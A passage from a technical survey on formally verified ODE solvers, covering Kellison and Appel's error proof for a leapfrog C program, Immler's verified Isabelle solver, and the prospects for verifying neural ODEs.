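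next q = q + h p − (h²/2) q, next p = p − (h/2)(q + next q).

Kellison and Appel's C program starts at q = 1 and p = 0 and takes 1,000 steps of size 1/32 in single precision. Their proof connects the program to the true solution in three links, with two mathematical models in between.

| Link in the proof | Largest difference after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| C program and floating-point model | none |
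| Floating-point model and solver in exact arithmetic | 0.00014 |
| Solver in exact arithmetic and true solution | 0.0306 |
| C program and true solution | 0.0308 |

The last two links use the usual method of bounding the error of one step and then its growth. Each step adds a discretization error of at most h³, or about 0.00003, and a rounding error of at most 1.4 × 10⁻⁷. It also magnifies errors from earlier steps by a factor of at most 1.000004.

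The rounding bound requires q and p to stay between −1.0041 and 1.0041, but showing that they do requires a bound on the rounding errors. Kellison and Appel avoid circular reasoning by proving both bounds together, one step at a time. If the bounds hold through a given step, the rounding errors so far are small enough for the bounds to hold at the next step.

The final bound is conservative. In exact arithmetic, leapfrog follows the right oscillation at a slightly wrong speed, and a direct calculation gives an error of about 0.0013 after 1,000 steps. The proof also covers only one starting state, while a safety certificate must cover a whole set of them.

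Kellison and Appel warn that adapting their framework to another equation or solver would take substantial work, though much of it could be automated. Their error analysis applies to other Lipschitz vector fields if the single-step errors have a uniform bound. For a neural ODE, the proof would need to bound the rounding error in every evaluation of the network, including in library functions such as tanh.

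Fabian Immler's 2018 dissertation, *A Verified ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (cited in *A formal proof of the Lax equivalence theorem for finite difference schemes*, 2021), presents a solver that computes sets containing the exact solutions. The proof assistant Isabelle checks that the solver's algorithm is correct. The solver therefore certifies the flow, whereas Kellison and Appel certify an ordinary program that returns a single approximate answer. Immler's solver builds on his earlier work with Johannes Hölzl, in which they proved in Isabelle that solutions exist and are unique. *Predicate Transformer Semantics for Hybrid Systems* (2019) uses the same foundation to verify systems that combine differential equations with discrete changes.

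None of these proofs involves a learned vector field. More recently, *Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE and Reusable Scalar Lemmas* (2026) used Isabelle to prove properties of a standard epidemic model with hand-written equations. The easiest neural ODE to treat in the same way as the leapfrog program would be a small network with a fixed-step solver, running on a CPU with a fixed order of operations.
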